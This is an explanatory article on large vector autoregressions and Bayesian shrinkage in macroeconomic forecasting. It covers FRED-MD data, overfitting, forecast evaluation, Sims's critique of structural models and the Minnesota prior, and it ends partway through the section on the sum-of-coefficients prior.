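# Large vector autoregressions and dynamic factor models in macroeconomic forecasting, and how many variables they need

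## Forecasting an economy from many series

Large vector autoregressions and dynamic factor models are statistical methods for forecasting an economy from many series. A series is the history of one economic variable, such as monthly payroll employment or the consumer price index. In a vector autoregression (VAR), past values of each variable can help predict all the others. A dynamic factor model condenses a large set of series into a few common movements, called factors, and forecasts from those. Central banks and academic economists use both methods, mostly to predict inflation, output and employment over the next few months or years.

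Both methods exist because economic data come in an inconvenient shape: there are hundreds of series to choose from, and each one is short.

### What a forecaster has to work with

Most testing of these models uses US data. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, a regional arm of the US central bank, publishes two free databases for this kind of work, FRED-MD (monthly) and FRED-QD (quarterly). McCracken and Ng (2021) describe the quarterly database in *FRED-QD*. It has 248 series, most of them starting in the first quarter of 1959. Economists call a set of N series over the same T periods a panel. *Misspecification-Robust Shrinkage and Selection for VAR Forecasts and IRFs* (2025) uses the August 2023 release, which has 245 series over 258 quarters, so N is almost as large as T.

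Monthly data provide more observations, but each adds limited new information because series such as employment change little from one month to the next. FRED-MD had 675 months of data by April 2015 (McCracken and Ng, 2015, *FRED-MD*). Those months contain only eight recessions, and researchers cannot collect a larger sample.

The most recent data are also incomplete, because agencies publish on different schedules. The July 2019 release of FRED-QD lacked 41 of its values for the second quarter, the August release lacked 18, and the quarter was complete only in September. Forecasters call this the ragged edge of the panel. Government shutdowns make it worse. After the autumn 2025 shutdown, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) issued no consumer price release for October, and it carried April's rent figures forward, so October rents show no change by construction. BLS also skipped the October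 employment report and published that month's payroll count with November's.

A forecaster uses these data to predict a variable such as inflation some months ahead. The forecast horizon, h, is the number of months between the last month of data and the month being forecast. A nowcast is an estimate of the current month's value made before the official figure is published.

### Autoregressions, least squares and overfitting

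The simplest serious forecast uses nothing but the target's own past. An autoregression with p lags, or AR(p), is the equation

y_t = c + φ₁y_{t−1} + … + φ_p y_{t−p} + e_t,

where y_t is the variable in period t, c and the φs are coefficients, and e_t is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. An AR(1) uses last period's value only, an AR(4) the last four. Least squares is the usual way to get the coefficients: choose the values that make the sum of the squared errors over the available history as small as possible. To forecast several periods ahead, one can feed each forecast back in as if it were data and repeat. The alternative is to regress the value h periods ahead directly on what is known today.

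Other variables can also go on the right-hand side, each as a regressor. Adding a regressor never worsens the fit to past data, because least squares can always set its coefficient to zero. It nearly always improves the fit, even if the regressor is noise.

In an invented example, inflation moves at random around 2 per cent, and a forecaster considers an indicator unrelated to it. The forecaster estimates two equations on quarters 1 to 4, one with only a constant and one that adds the indicator, and then forecasts quarters 5 to 8. Least squares gives a constant of 2 in both equations and a coefficient of 0.5 on the indicator.

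| Quarter | Inflation | Indicator, one quarter earlier | Prediction without it | Prediction with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | +1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3 | +1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1 | +1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 3 | +1 | 2 | 2.5 |

The indicator halves the mean squared error in the first four quarters, from 0.50 to 0.25, but raises it from 0.50 to 0.75 in the next four. The coefficient of 0.5 reflected a chance pattern in the first year that did not recur. This is overfitting, in which an equation fits noise in its sample and carries it into the forecast.

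Suppose an equation has k coefficients and T observations, and its unexplained part has variance σ². Under textbook conditions, the average squared error is σ²(1 − k/T) inside the sample and σ²(1 + k/T) for new outcomes at the same regressor values. A useless coefficient therefore lowers the in-sample error by σ²/T and raises the forecast error by the same amount. With 300 months of data, that is a third of one per cent of σ². Monthly models often include twelve lags of each variable, so one more useless series adds twelve coefficients and raises the forecast error by about 4 per cent of σ². A hundred series with twelve lags would need 1,200 coefficients from 300 observations, and least squares would then have no unique answer. In a VAR, every variable also has its own equation to estimate. Stock and Watson (2001), in *Vector Autoregressions*, count 333 coefficients for nine variables and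 four lags.

A regressor with real information lowers σ², and it improves the forecast if σ² falls by enough to offset the error from estimating the extra coefficients. This has to be tested, and the result can change with the period. McCracken and Ng forecast US industrial production twelve months ahead with one factor and then with two. Adding the second factor raised the mean squared error from 9.22 to 11.20 over 1990–2003, but cut it by a third, from 21.14 to 14.25, over 1970–2003.

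### How economists test a forecast

Because a model's fit to past data is weak evidence of how well it will forecast, economists test it on data it has not used. They pick a date in the past, estimate the model on observations up to that date, forecast h periods ahead and record the error. Then they move forward one period and repeat. Stock and Watson did this quarter by quarter from 1985 to 2000, at horizons of two, four and eight quarters. The training window is called expanding if it keeps its starting date and grows, and rolling if it drops old observations as new ones come in. A rolling window adapts faster when the economy changes, but it leaves fewer observations for estimation.

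The usual score is the mean squared forecast error (MSFE), the average squared error over all forecasts in the test. Its square root, the RMSFE, is in the units of the target. Neither number means much alone, because oil prices are harder to forecast than payrolls in calm years. Studies therefore divide a model's error by that of a simple benchmark, and a ratio below 1 means the model did better. In the invented example, the indicator's relative MSFE is 0.75/0.50, or 1.5.

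Some authors report the ratio of MSFEs and others the ratio of RMSFEs, which is its square root. A relative MSFE of 0.81 is therefore the same result as a relative RMSFE of 0.90, although the first looks like a gain of 19 per cent and the second a gain of 10 per cent. This difference can easily mislead readers who compare two papers.

The benchmarks differ too, and no formula converts between them. Three are common:

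- The random walk with drift starts from the latest value and adds the average past change.
- The AR(1) uses one lag of the target.
- The AR(4) uses four, and with quarterly data that covers a full year.

Relative MSFEs from studies with different benchmarks are not directly comparable, even after converting between MSFE and root MSFE ratios. Suppose a model has an MSFE of 8.1, an AR(1) has 10, and a random walk has 13.5. The model's relative MSFE is 0.81 against the AR(1) and 0.60 against the random walk, although its forecasts are identical. Stock and Watson compared a three-variable VAR with both an AR(4) and a random walk, which predicts no change. The VAR did no worse than the AR(4) and sometimes better, while both beat the random walk. A reader who saw only the comparison with the random walk would overrate the VAR. The choice of test period matters as well; some recent tests leave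 out the first half of 2020, when the pandemic produced errors large enough to dominate the results.

### Final data and real-time data

Another difficulty is that agencies revise the data they publish, sometimes for decades. In *Forecasting with Real-Time Macroeconomic Data*, Croushore (2005) traces US output growth for the first quarter of 1977 through 108 vintages, each of which is the data as they stood on a particular date. The annual rate was 5.2 per cent in the first release, as high as 9.6 per cent in vintages from 1981 and 1982, and 4.9 per cent by 2004.

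Payroll employment, which many people treat as hard data, is also revised a good deal. The monthly figure comes from a survey of almost 120,000 businesses and government bodies. The survey misses job losses at firms that have closed and gains at firms too new to be in it. BLS later corrects the count against unemployment insurance filings, which cover nearly the whole workforce. These corrections lowered the count by 598,000 jobs for the year to March 2024, 898,000 for the year to March 2025, and a preliminary 79,000 for the year after that (Baker 2026, *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers*).

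Croushore describes three ways that revisions affect a forecast. They change the data that go into the equation and the estimated coefficients, and they can change the choice of model, such as the number of lags. The data within one vintage also vary in quality. The encyclopedia article *Data revisions and real-time forecasting* points out that last month's value is a first release, while a value from ten years ago has been revised many times. Ordinary estimation treats the two values alike.

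Forecasting models can therefore be tested on final data or in real time, and *Forecasts with Bayesian vector autoregressions under real time conditions* (2020) does both. A test on final data takes the latest vintage and cuts it off at each past date. A real-time test uses the vintage that existed at each date. Testing on final data is much less work, but it can greatly overstate a model's accuracy. Croushore's example is the US index of leading indicators, which the Commerce Department designed to give early warning of recessions. In the December 1989 vintage, the index turns down ahead of the recession that began in November 1973. In the September 1974 vintage, ten months into that recession, the index was still rising. The department had since revised the underlying data and, more importantly, rebuilt the index after it failed.

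A real-time test must also specify which vintage of the data counts as the truth. *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) scores each forecast against the figures available about six months after the target month. First releases would be noisier, and scoring against today's figures would penalize the model for changes of definition that nobody could have foreseen.

### FRED-MD, the standard panel

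Until about 2015, researchers built their own panels, often from commercial databases whose licences forbade sharing, and two people starting with the same raw data could end up analysing different numbers. FRED-MD, which McCracken and Ng built with the St. Louis Fed's data staff, removed most of that problem. The staff update it every month and deal with discontinued series and changed definitions. The St. Louis Fed's *FRED-MD and FRED-QD* page has monthly vintages going back to August 1999, which make real-time tests on a large panel practical.

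The series fall into eight groups: output and income; the labour market; housing; consumption, orders and inventories; money and credit; interest and exchange rates; prices; and the stock market. Coverage is uneven, with 32 of the 134 series in the 2015 version describing the labour market, including separate series for people out of work for under 5 weeks, 5 to 14 weeks and 15 to 26 weeks. Many of the series move together, so the hundredth rarely adds as much new information as the tenth.

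Most of the series trend upwards, which is a problem for methods that assume stationarity. A series is stationary if its average, its variance and its links to its own past stay the same over time. The price level plainly fails that test. FRED-MD therefore comes with a code for each series that says how to transform it:

- Interest-rate spreads stay as they are.
- Housing starts go into logarithms.
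- The unemployment rate becomes its monthly change.
- Industrial production becomes the change in its logarithm, which is close to its growth rate.
- Consumer prices become the change in the change of the logarithm, in other words the change in inflation.

Researchers mostly apply these codes without questioning them. For example, *Bayesian precision factor models for high-dimensional macroeconomic time series* (2026) uses the quarterly set exactly as distributed. But the choice of codes affects forecast accuracy. In their quarterly paper, McCracken and Ng replaced the standard codes with ones based on statistical tests of each series. Forecasts of prices typically improved, while forecasts of real activity and financial series more often got worse.

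The contents of the standard panel, FRED-MD, change over time, partly because of licensing. Carriero and colleagues, whose test follows the official releases, start with 112 series in the August 1999 vintage and end with 126 in December 2024, but the 2015 version had 134. The St. Louis Fed's *Changes to FRED-MD* lists one addition since then, an index of stock-market volatility, and nine removals. Seven of the nine were business survey series, removed in June 2016 at the request of their owner, the Institute for Supply Management. Three of those seven had been among the ten series most closely tied to the panel's main common movement.

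A forecaster of payroll employment using the December 2024 vintage has the history of payrolls and 125 other series. An autoregression uses none of the 125, and least squares cannot reliably estimate coefficients on all of them and their lags. To choose a model between these extremes, the forecaster has to weigh how much each additional series improves the forecast against the estimation error it adds.

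## Sims's proposal to let every variable enter every equation

In the 1960s and 1970s, the builders of large forecasting models chose the variables for each equation separately. They gave each equation, such as those for consumption, housing starts and wages, a handful of explanatory variables that theory or experience suggested, and left out the model's other variables. In 1980 the American economist Christopher Sims argued that theory could justify very few of these omissions, and proposed estimating large models in which every variable enters every equation. Sims shared the 2011 Nobel prize in economics with Thomas Sargent. He died on March 14, 2026, according to Princeton University's *Christopher Sims, revolutionary macroeconomist, Nobel laureate and generous mentor, dies at 83* (2026).

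### Why the large models left variables out

A structural model is a system of equations, each describing one part of the economy, such as how much households spend or how firms set prices. The first very large one for the United States, the Brookings model, appeared in 1965. In his Nobel lecture, *Statistical Modeling of Monetary Policy and Its Effects* (2011), Sims counted about 150 estimated equations in it and about 44 quarters of data. Least squares cannot estimate more than 44 coefficients in an equation from 44 observations, so the builders had to assume in advance that most variables did not enter a given equation.

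Exclusions served a second purpose, which economists call identification. Every recorded price and quantity of wheat is a point where supply met demand, and economists cannot tell from the records alone which of the two moved. If the weather shifts supply but does not affect demand, the changes in price and quantity that follow bad weather trace out the demand curve. Economists can then estimate the demand equation because it excludes the weather.

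A few years after the Brookings model, the Federal Reserve, MIT and the University of Pennsylvania jointly built another macroeconometric model. *The ordinary business of macroeconometric modelling* (Backhouse and Cherrier, 2019) reconstructs the work from the builders' letters. Graduate students each took a sector, worked mostly alone for months and sent back a block of equations. The team joined the blocks and ran the whole model forward for up to 38 quarters, feeding each forecast into the next, and the results often exploded. In December 1967 Albert Ando wrote to his co-leader Franco Modigliani that the rent equation was so poor they had left it out of the simulation. The following March Frank de Leeuw, at the Federal Reserve, reported that the errors shrank if he gave current income less weight in the consumption equation. Modigliani objected that current income had been included because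 households spend some of their temporary income on durable goods.

Ando later defended this way of working. He argued that economic theory mostly describes an economy at rest, and that a usable model of a changing economy needs drastic simplification. In his view, the builders had to judge informally whether their approximations were good enough, because they had no statistical theory for deciding this. He thought Sims's alternative rested on arbitrary assumptions too.

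### The case against the exclusions

Sims (1980), in *Macroeconomics and Reality*, called the identification of these models "incredible", in the literal sense of not believable. He first criticized the economic theory behind the exclusions. A household that spends more on meat has less left for shoes, so any price that belongs in the demand equation for meat also belongs, in principle, in the one for shoes. The same holds for consumption, labour supply and the demand for financial assets, because the same people make all these decisions. An economist who studies only the meat market can sensibly ignore the price of shoes, but when many such equations are combined into one model, their omissions may together imply behaviour that nobody would defend. Sims accepted some exclusions, such as leaving the weather out of the demand equation for bread, since it affects the grain harvest but hardly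 affects appetite. But he thought that a large model had few of these compared with its number of equations.

Model builders could also use past values for identification. If last quarter's price appears in the supply equation but not in the demand equation, it can serve the same purpose as the weather. This requires knowing how many lags belong in each equation, which economists in practice estimate from the data. The econometrician Michio Hatanaka had shown that if the lag lengths are unknown, further lags of a variable no longer count towards identification. Each variable that the model explains then needs a separate variable from outside the system to identify its effect wherever it appears on the right-hand side.

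On paper, the Fed–MIT–Penn model could pass this test. One version treated over 90 variables as exogenous, or determined outside the system it modeled, and most of its equations contained no more than six or eight variables. Sims doubted that many of the exogenous variables really were. The builders had treated farm prices and export volumes as exogenous because explaining them would have taken too much work. They had done the same with federal spending and the Federal Reserve's discount rate because these were policy instruments, although policy responds to the economy.

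Expectations make it harder to justify leaving a variable out of an equation. A frost in Brazil reduces the supply of coffee, but it can also raise American demand, because Americans who read about the frost may stock up before the price rises. An equation for American demand therefore can't safely leave out Brazilian temperatures. Anything that helps people predict a price can affect demand in this way.

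Some economists argued that assuming people forecast as well as possible could still make identification possible. Under that assumption, Brazilian weather can affect American demand only through the best available forecast of the price, which is itself a restriction. Sims replied that this approach works only if expected prices vary enough, and in the right way, for their effect to show in the data. He gave the example of a firm that must hire one period ahead. If shifts in demand are unpredictable, the firm always expects average demand and hires the same number of workers. Even unlimited data on its hiring would then not show how it would respond to a change in expected demand.

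### How the large models forecast

Sims called the large models useful tools and did not argue that they forecast badly, but he suspected that restricting them more systematically would improve their forecasts. In support he cited two tests of the Fed–MIT–Penn model, by Nelson (1972), in *The Prediction Performance of the FRB-MIT-PENN Model of the U.S. Economy*, and by Cooper and Nelson (1975), in *The Ex Ante Prediction Performance of the St. Louis and FRB-MIT-PENN…*. He gave no figures from either.

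A different Cooper published detailed figures for other models of the period. Ronald Cooper (1972), in *The Predictive Performance of Quarterly Econometric Models of the United States*, re-estimated seven structural models on a common set of data. He then compared their forecasts with those of autoregressions, over a later period that he had kept out of the estimation. These are the mean squared errors for two measures of income:

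| Model | Personal income | Disposable personal income |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 1.265 | 17.98 |
| Fromm | 6.807 | 51.67 |
| Wharton-EFU | 24.23 | 66.54 |
| Goldfeld | no forecast | 224.7 |
| Klein | 335.8 | 335.3 |
| Liu | no forecast | 399.6 |
| OBE | 717.8 | 585.3 |

For personal income, the best structural model had a mean squared forecast error 5.4 times that of the autoregression, and the worst had one 567 times as large. The structural models did better on spending, where the autoregressions were more accurate for only about 30 per cent of the components, and the Fromm model gave the best forecast of real output. But the autoregressions were more accurate for about 90 per cent of the components on the income side of the national accounts and for nearly all price indexes and financial variables.

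The comparison is a little unfair to the structural models, because their operators normally used judgement to adjust the raw output and Cooper allowed no adjustments. He cites a study by Adams and Evans in which the Wharton model, used with judgement, beat several leading business forecasters over five years. On the other hand, Cooper gave the models the actual values of their exogenous variables, which forecasters don't have when they make their forecasts. Many of the equations were also unstable. Of 18 consumption equations, 14 failed a test of whether they stayed the same between the estimation period and the forecast period.

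None of this favours putting every variable into every equation. An autoregression uses only past values of the target variable, so it excludes more than any of the structural models. Its success suggests that exclusions chosen for identification were poorly suited to forecasting, and that having few coefficients is a large advantage.

### The vector autoregression

Sims proposed to "estimate large-scale macromodels as unrestricted reduced forms, treating all variables as endogenous". Endogenous variables are those the model explains. In his reduced form, each of them depends only on past values, and no equation is meant to describe the behavior of households or firms. By "unrestricted" he meant free of restrictions based on supposed prior knowledge, though any model still needs some limit on the number of lags. Economists use theory in a second stage, when they state a hypothesis as a restriction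 on the estimated system and test it. If the hypothesis survives, they may build it into the model.

The system he used is the vector autoregression. With Y_t as the list of n variables in period t, it is

Y_t = B₀ + B₁Y_{t−1} + … + B_pY_{t−p} + u_t,

where B₀ is a list of n constants, each of B₁ to B_p is an n-by-n table of coefficients, and u_t holds the n errors. For money m and income x with one lag, and leaving out the constants, it amounts to two ordinary regressions:

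m_t = a₁m_{t−1} + a₂x_{t−1} + u_{m,t}

x_t = b₁m_{t−1} + b₂x_{t−1} + u_{x,t}

Least squares estimates each equation separately, and the system then produces forecasts in the same way as a single autoregression.

The economist chooses the variables beforehand, and the data then determine the coefficients. If a₂ comes out close to zero, income still stays in the money equation. Cooley and LeRoy (1985), in *Atheoretical Macroeconometrics*, note that prior information guides only the choice of variables and the number of lags. Sims used some judgement in choosing his own variables. He began with five for the United States and added import prices because he suspected that they would account for a break in the data in the early 1970s. His proposal gives a forecaster with 125 candidate series no rule for choosing among them.

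Sims estimated a system of only six variables: money, real output, unemployment, wages, the price level and import prices. Each equation included four quarterly lags of every variable, for a total of 6 × 6 × 4 = 144 lag coefficients. He fitted the system separately to US data for 1949–75 and West German data for 1958–76. He also tried eight lags, but a test did not reject the four-lag version for either country.

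Economists often estimated equations for wages and prices as if everything else in them were exogenous. In the second stage, the data from both countries firmly rejected this assumption. Unemployment, which was central to wages in theory, mattered little in the estimated wage equations. The money supply directly affected wages but not prices.

Even this small system had many parameters for the data available. Each US equation had 24 lag coefficients, a constant and a time trend to estimate from 108 quarters. By the textbook formula σ²(1 + k/T), estimating them raises the forecast error variance by about 24 per cent. Sims found that the coefficients oscillated and made little sense individually. Over very long horizons, prices, wages and money in the US system drifted absurdly out of step, but the system behaved well over any horizon that matters to a forecaster.

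### Objections about causes and objections about forecasts

Much of the early argument over VARs concerned causation. Cooley and LeRoy accepted VARs for forecasting, describing data and some tests of theories, but rejected using them to establish what causes what or to predict the effect of a policy.

Their argument is easiest to see with money and income. Suppose that the two affect each other within the same quarter:

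m_t = θx_t + β₁m_{t−1} + β₂x_{t−1} + ε_t

x_t = γm_t + δ₁m_{t−1} + δ₂x_{t−1} + η_t

Substituting the second equation into the first and solving for m_t gives the VAR's coefficient on past income in the money equation:

a₂ = (β₂ + θδ₂)/(1 − θγ).

If θ is 0.5, δ₂ is 0.4 and β₂ is −0.2, then a₂ is zero, and past income does not help predict money once past money is known. Economists then say that income does not Granger-cause money. Money still depends on income, because an extra unit of income raises money by half a unit in the same quarter. But someone who only wants to forecast next quarter's money can ignore past income. They can make the forecast from a₁ and a₂ without knowing θ or γ.

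In 1972, Sims found that money helped to predict income but income did not help to predict money. He took this as evidence that money was driving income. Christiano (2012), in *Christopher A. Sims and Vector Autoregressions*, recounts that when Sims later added an interest rate, money lost its predictive power for output and Sims withdrew the conclusion. The choice of variables can therefore overturn a causal interpretation even when the statistics are sound.

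Economists also need assumptions to trace the effects of a shock through the system. The errors in a VAR tend to move together, so economists have to decide which variable moved first. In Christiano's algebra, the errors of a six-variable system provide 21 variances and covariances, but separating the errors into independent shocks requires 36 numbers. The other 15 have to come from assumptions. Sims put money first and import prices last, and conceded that there was no unique best order. Changing the order changes the estimated effects of a money shock but not the forecasts.

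Leamer (1985), in *Vector Autoregressions for Causal Inference?*, took it for granted that VARs could be very useful for forecasting, but argued that they could not support causal claims without prior theory. Finding that one variable regularly moves before another establishes what he preferred to call "precedence". To know what a change in government policy would do, one must either try it or have a theory that explains why past data resemble such a trial. Leamer did not want to return to the old models either, since he found Sims's criticisms of them telling. He doubted that any method could draw convincing causal conclusions from macroeconomic data.

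One causal objection also applies to forecasting. Robert Lucas had argued in 1976 that people take the government's policy rule into account when they form expectations. A new rule therefore changes their behaviour and the coefficients of any reduced form, so forecasts based on the old coefficients can go wrong. Sims accepted this argument, but thought that most policy work consists of carrying out an existing rule. His own tests for breaks showed that the US system had clearly changed after 1971, but most of the change was in the equation for import prices, and he attributed it mainly to the commodity boom of 1973–74. The evidence of change in the other five equations was weak, with a significance level of 0.07.

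### Counting the coefficients

For forecasting, the harder problem is the number of coefficients. With p lags of each of n variables, each equation has np lag coefficients and a constant, so the n equations together have n²p lag coefficients and n constants. Stock and Watson's system of nine variables with four lags therefore has 324 lag coefficients and nine constants, or 333 in total.

| Variables (n) | Lags (p) | Lag coefficients per equation (np) | Lag coefficients in the system (n²p) |
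|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 quarters | 24 | 144 |
| 20 | 13 months | 260 | 5,200 |
| 131 | 13 months | 1,703 | 223,093 |

Doubling the number of variables quadruples the total number of coefficients. Least squares estimates each equation separately, so the length of the data should be compared with the number of coefficients per equation. With 675 months of data, about the length of FRED-MD in 2015, the 20-variable system can be estimated, but its 260 coefficients per equation raise the forecast error by nearly 40 per cent of σ². With around fifty variables, each equation has as many coefficients as observations, so it fits the past perfectly whatever the data contain. With 131 variables, least squares has no unique solution.

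Sims wrote in *Macroeconomics and Reality* that the number of parameters "grows with the square of the number of variables", and that larger systems would need some further constraint. He called finding the best constraint an open problem. He had also explained that in models with many coefficients, restricted estimates can easily forecast better than unrestricted ones even if the restrictions are false. Very false restrictions make forecasts worse, but he expected model builders to notice those because the fit would be so bad. He used this to explain how models whose identifying restrictions were not credible could still satisfy the people who used them.

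Dropping a variable can improve a forecast even when its true coefficient is not zero, because estimating the coefficient adds error. With 108 quarters of data, each estimated coefficient adds a little under 1 per cent of σ² to the mean squared forecast error. If a regressor is unrelated to the others and accounts for less variance than that, dropping it improves the forecast.

A hundred such regressors, each accounting for half a per cent of σ², together account for half of σ². A model that drops them all has a forecast error of about 1.5σ², and one that keeps them all has an error of about 1.9σ². Dropping them is better, but it discards their information. A milder restriction than exclusion might recover some of it.

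One approach Sims suggested was a class of index models he had developed with Sargent, in which a few unobserved indexes account for the links between the variables. The other was to restrict the coefficients by Bayesian methods, as Robert Shiller and Leamer had done for the lags in single equations, although he saw no obvious way to extend their work to a whole system. Robert Litterman, a doctoral student of his at the University of Minnesota, found a way. Litterman's rule, which pulls each equation towards a random walk, became known as the Minnesota prior.

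## How shrinkage makes a large VAR estimable

Shrinkage keeps every variable in the equation but moves each coefficient part of the way from its least-squares estimate towards a value the forecaster has chosen in advance. If the hundred weak regressors in the earlier example are unrelated to one another, shrinking their coefficients towards zero by multiplying each estimate by 0.35 gives a forecast error of about 1.32σ², against 1.5σ² from dropping them all and 1.9σ² from keeping them all unshrunk. Each regressor contributes 0.5 per cent of σ², and estimating its coefficient from 108 quarters adds an error of 0.93 per cent, so the multiplier is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.93), or 0.35. It need not be exact, since 0.2 and 0.5 both give about 1.36σ².

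Bayesian statistics offers a systematic way to set these multipliers. The forecaster first chooses a probability distribution for each coefficient, called the prior, and then combines it with the data to get a new distribution, the posterior. Litterman (1986), in *Forecasting with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions*, argued that the usual choice between including and excluding a variable forces economists into one of two extreme priors. They act as if they are certain the coefficient is zero when they exclude the variable, and as if they know nothing about the coefficient when they include it.

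Litterman compared the approaches on artificial data. The outcome depended on six regressors, and he drew their coefficients at random so that the later ones were usually smaller. In the hardest case he had 13 observations, and the regressors explained 27 per cent of the outcome's variance. The squared error of the estimated coefficients averaged 4.23 for least squares on all six regressors, 0.90 for least squares on the first one only, and 0.62 for shrinkage. Shrinkage had an unfair advantage, because he gave it the distribution he had drawn the coefficients from. But when he made the prior variances four times too large, the error was 0.81, still lower than with any of the exclusions he tried. With 31 observations and regressors that explained 97 per cent of the variance, least squares on all six did about as well as shrinkage.

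### The Minnesota prior

A VAR needs priors for hundreds or thousands of coefficients, too many to set one by one. Litterman's rule sets all these priors with a few numbers. A random walk with drift describes many economic variables reasonably well, so in the equation for variable i, the prior mean is 1 for the variable's own first lag and 0 for every other lag coefficient. At these prior means, each variable follows its own random walk. The prior for the constant is flat, so the data alone determine the drift.

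A random walk is a poor starting point for a series that keeps returning to its average. The forecaster can instead set the prior mean of the coefficient on the series' own first lag to 0, like those of the other coefficients. The starting point is then white noise, or unpredictable movement around a constant. Bańbura, Giannone and Reichlin (2010), in *Large Bayesian Vector Auto Regressions*, did this for stationary series in VARs with up to 131 variables. They kept employment and prices in log levels and gave them a prior mean of 1.

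The prior variance determines how far the data can move a coefficient from its prior mean. For the coefficient on lag k of variable j in the equation for variable i, the variance is

λ²/k² if j = i, and

ϑ(λ²/k²)(σ_i²/σ_j²) if j ≠ i.

The tightness λ is the prior standard deviation of the coefficient on a variable's own first lag. At λ = 0.2, the prior gives that coefficient about a 95 per cent probability of lying between 0.6 and 1.4. At λ = 0 the data have no influence on the estimates, and as λ grows without limit the estimates approach those from least squares.

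Dividing by k² reflects the belief that older values matter less, so the prior standard deviation for the twelfth lag is a twelfth of that for the first. This makes the choice of lag length less important. Litterman objected to cutting off the lags after lag k because it implies complete ignorance about lag k and complete certainty about lag k + 1.

The ratio σ_i²/σ_j² adjusts the prior for differences in the variables' scale, where σ_i² is the variance of the errors from an autoregression for variable i alone. Suppose that a typical monthly error, or surprise, is 0.1 per cent for employment and 5 per cent for housing starts. A coefficient of 0.02 on housing starts in the employment equation would then turn a typical surprise in housing starts into a typical surprise in employment. Multiplying the prior standard deviation by σ_i/σ_j, here 0.1/5, gives λ the same meaning for every pair of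 variables.

The last number, ϑ, lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks the lags of other variables more than a variable's own lags. Litterman applied his version to the standard deviation instead of the variance. He used 0.2 in his first tests and 0.3 in the model he later forecast with, which correspond to ϑ = 0.04 and 0.09. Bańbura and colleagues removed the extra shrinkage by setting ϑ to 1, because this makes a large system much easier to compute.

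Litterman acknowledged that none of this comes from economic theory. He thought the most objectionable parts were the flat prior on the constant and the random walk, but he expected neither to do much harm, because the prior is loosest there and the data have the most influence.

### How much weight the data get

A simplified example shows the effect of λ. Suppose that all variables have surprises of size 1 and that least squares would estimate a first-lag coefficient with a standard error of 0.10, so its sampling variance is 0.01. The posterior mean is then a weighted average,

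w × (least-squares estimate) + (1 − w) × (prior mean), with w = λ²/(λ² + 0.01).

For lag k, λ²/k² replaces λ². The table uses the values of λ that Bańbura and colleagues chose for their three larger models. The last column shows how shrinkage changes a variable's own first-lag coefficient when the least-squares estimate is 0.80 and the prior mean is 1.

| Variables | λ | Weight on data, lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 12 | Own first lag after shrinkage |
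|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.262 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.108 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 131 | 0.035 | 0.11 | 0.03 | under 0.01 | 0.98 |

The example assumes normal errors with a known variance, uncorrelated regressors, and a standard error of 0.10 in all three models. Real economic series are correlated, so the results would differ considerably.

Although the data get a weight of only 0.11 in estimating each coefficient of the largest model, they can still strongly affect its forecast when many variables move together. Suppose that a hundred of the variables were exact copies of one another. The forecast would then depend only on the sum of their hundred coefficients. If each coefficient has a prior variance of 0.035², the sum has a prior variance of 0.1225, or a standard deviation of 0.35. If the estimate of the sum has a standard error of 0.10, the weight on the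 data is 0.92. Movements that many series share therefore still affect the forecast, while a movement in only one series hardly affects it. Bańbura and colleagues relied on a theoretical result of this kind by De Mol and co-authors, which also explains why shrinkage and principal components often give similar forecasts.

### Artificial observations

Forecasters can impose the Minnesota prior with ordinary least squares by adding invented rows to the data, known as dummy observations. Take a single coefficient with prior mean b₀ and prior variance λ², and an error variance of 1. The forecaster adds one row in which the regressor is 1/λ and the outcome is b₀/λ. Least squares on the longer data set gives

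b = (Σxy + b₀/λ²)/(Σx² + 1/λ²),

where the sums run over the real observations. A standard error of 0.10 means that Σx² is 100. At λ = 0.108 the invented row adds 86 to it, so the data get a weight of 100/186, or 0.54, as in the table. If x has a variance of 1, the prior is worth about 86 months of data. At λ = 0.262 it is worth about 15 months, and at λ = 0.035 about 816.

A full VAR needs one such row for every lag of every variable. The row for lag k of variable j has kσ_j/λ in that regressor's column and zeros in the others. Its outcomes are also zero, except that a persistent variable's first lag has σ_j/λ as the outcome in that variable's own equation. Another n rows set the prior for the error variances, and a final row sets a very loose prior on the constants. With 131 variables and 13 lags, this comes to 1,835 artificial rows. Bańbura and colleagues estimated each model on ten years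 of monthly data at a time, so they had at most 120 real rows. That is too few to determine the 1,704 coefficients in each equation, but adding the artificial rows makes estimation possible.

All 131 equations have the same regressors, and with ϑ = 1 they can also share the same artificial regressor rows. Estimating the whole system therefore requires inverting only one matrix, with 1,704 rows and columns. If ϑ is below 1, this shortcut no longer works, because the artificial rows depend on which variable's lags are the equation's own. Litterman had used a ϑ below 1 and estimated his equations one at a time. Estimating his seven-variable system jointly would have meant inverting a matrix with 301 rows, which he considered too much computation.

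### The sum-of-coefficients prior

The Minnesota prior treats all the coefficients as independent, which can imply far too much uncertainty about the forecast. In *A Nine-Variable Probabilistic Macroeconomic Forecasting Model*, Sims (1993) gives the example of a variable's own first lag, whose coefficient might reasonably have a prior standard deviation of about 0.16. Taken alone, this implies a standard error for the first forecast equal to 16 per cent of the variable's level. Few forecasters are that unsure about next quarter's price level. They expect other coefficients to offset one that is far from its prior mean.

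The sum-of-coefficients prior, which Doan, Litterman and Sims proposed in *Forecasting and Conditional Projection Using Realistic Prior Distributions* (1984), builds in this offsetting. It pulls the sum of a variable's own lag coefficients towards 1, and the sum of the coefficients on each other variable towards 0, because if a variable has stayed at one level for a while, that level is a good forecast. Coefficients of 1.3 and −0.3 on a variable's own first two lags sum to 1 and so fit this prior perfectly, although each is 0.3 away from its Minnesota mean, while coefficients of 0.9 and 0 sum to only 0.9 and do not fit it.

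This prior adds one more artificial row per variable. In that row, the outcome and all the lags of the variable equal its average level, and the constant and the lags of the other variables are zero. The forecaster divides the whole row by a second tightness number, τ, so a smaller τ gives the row more weight.

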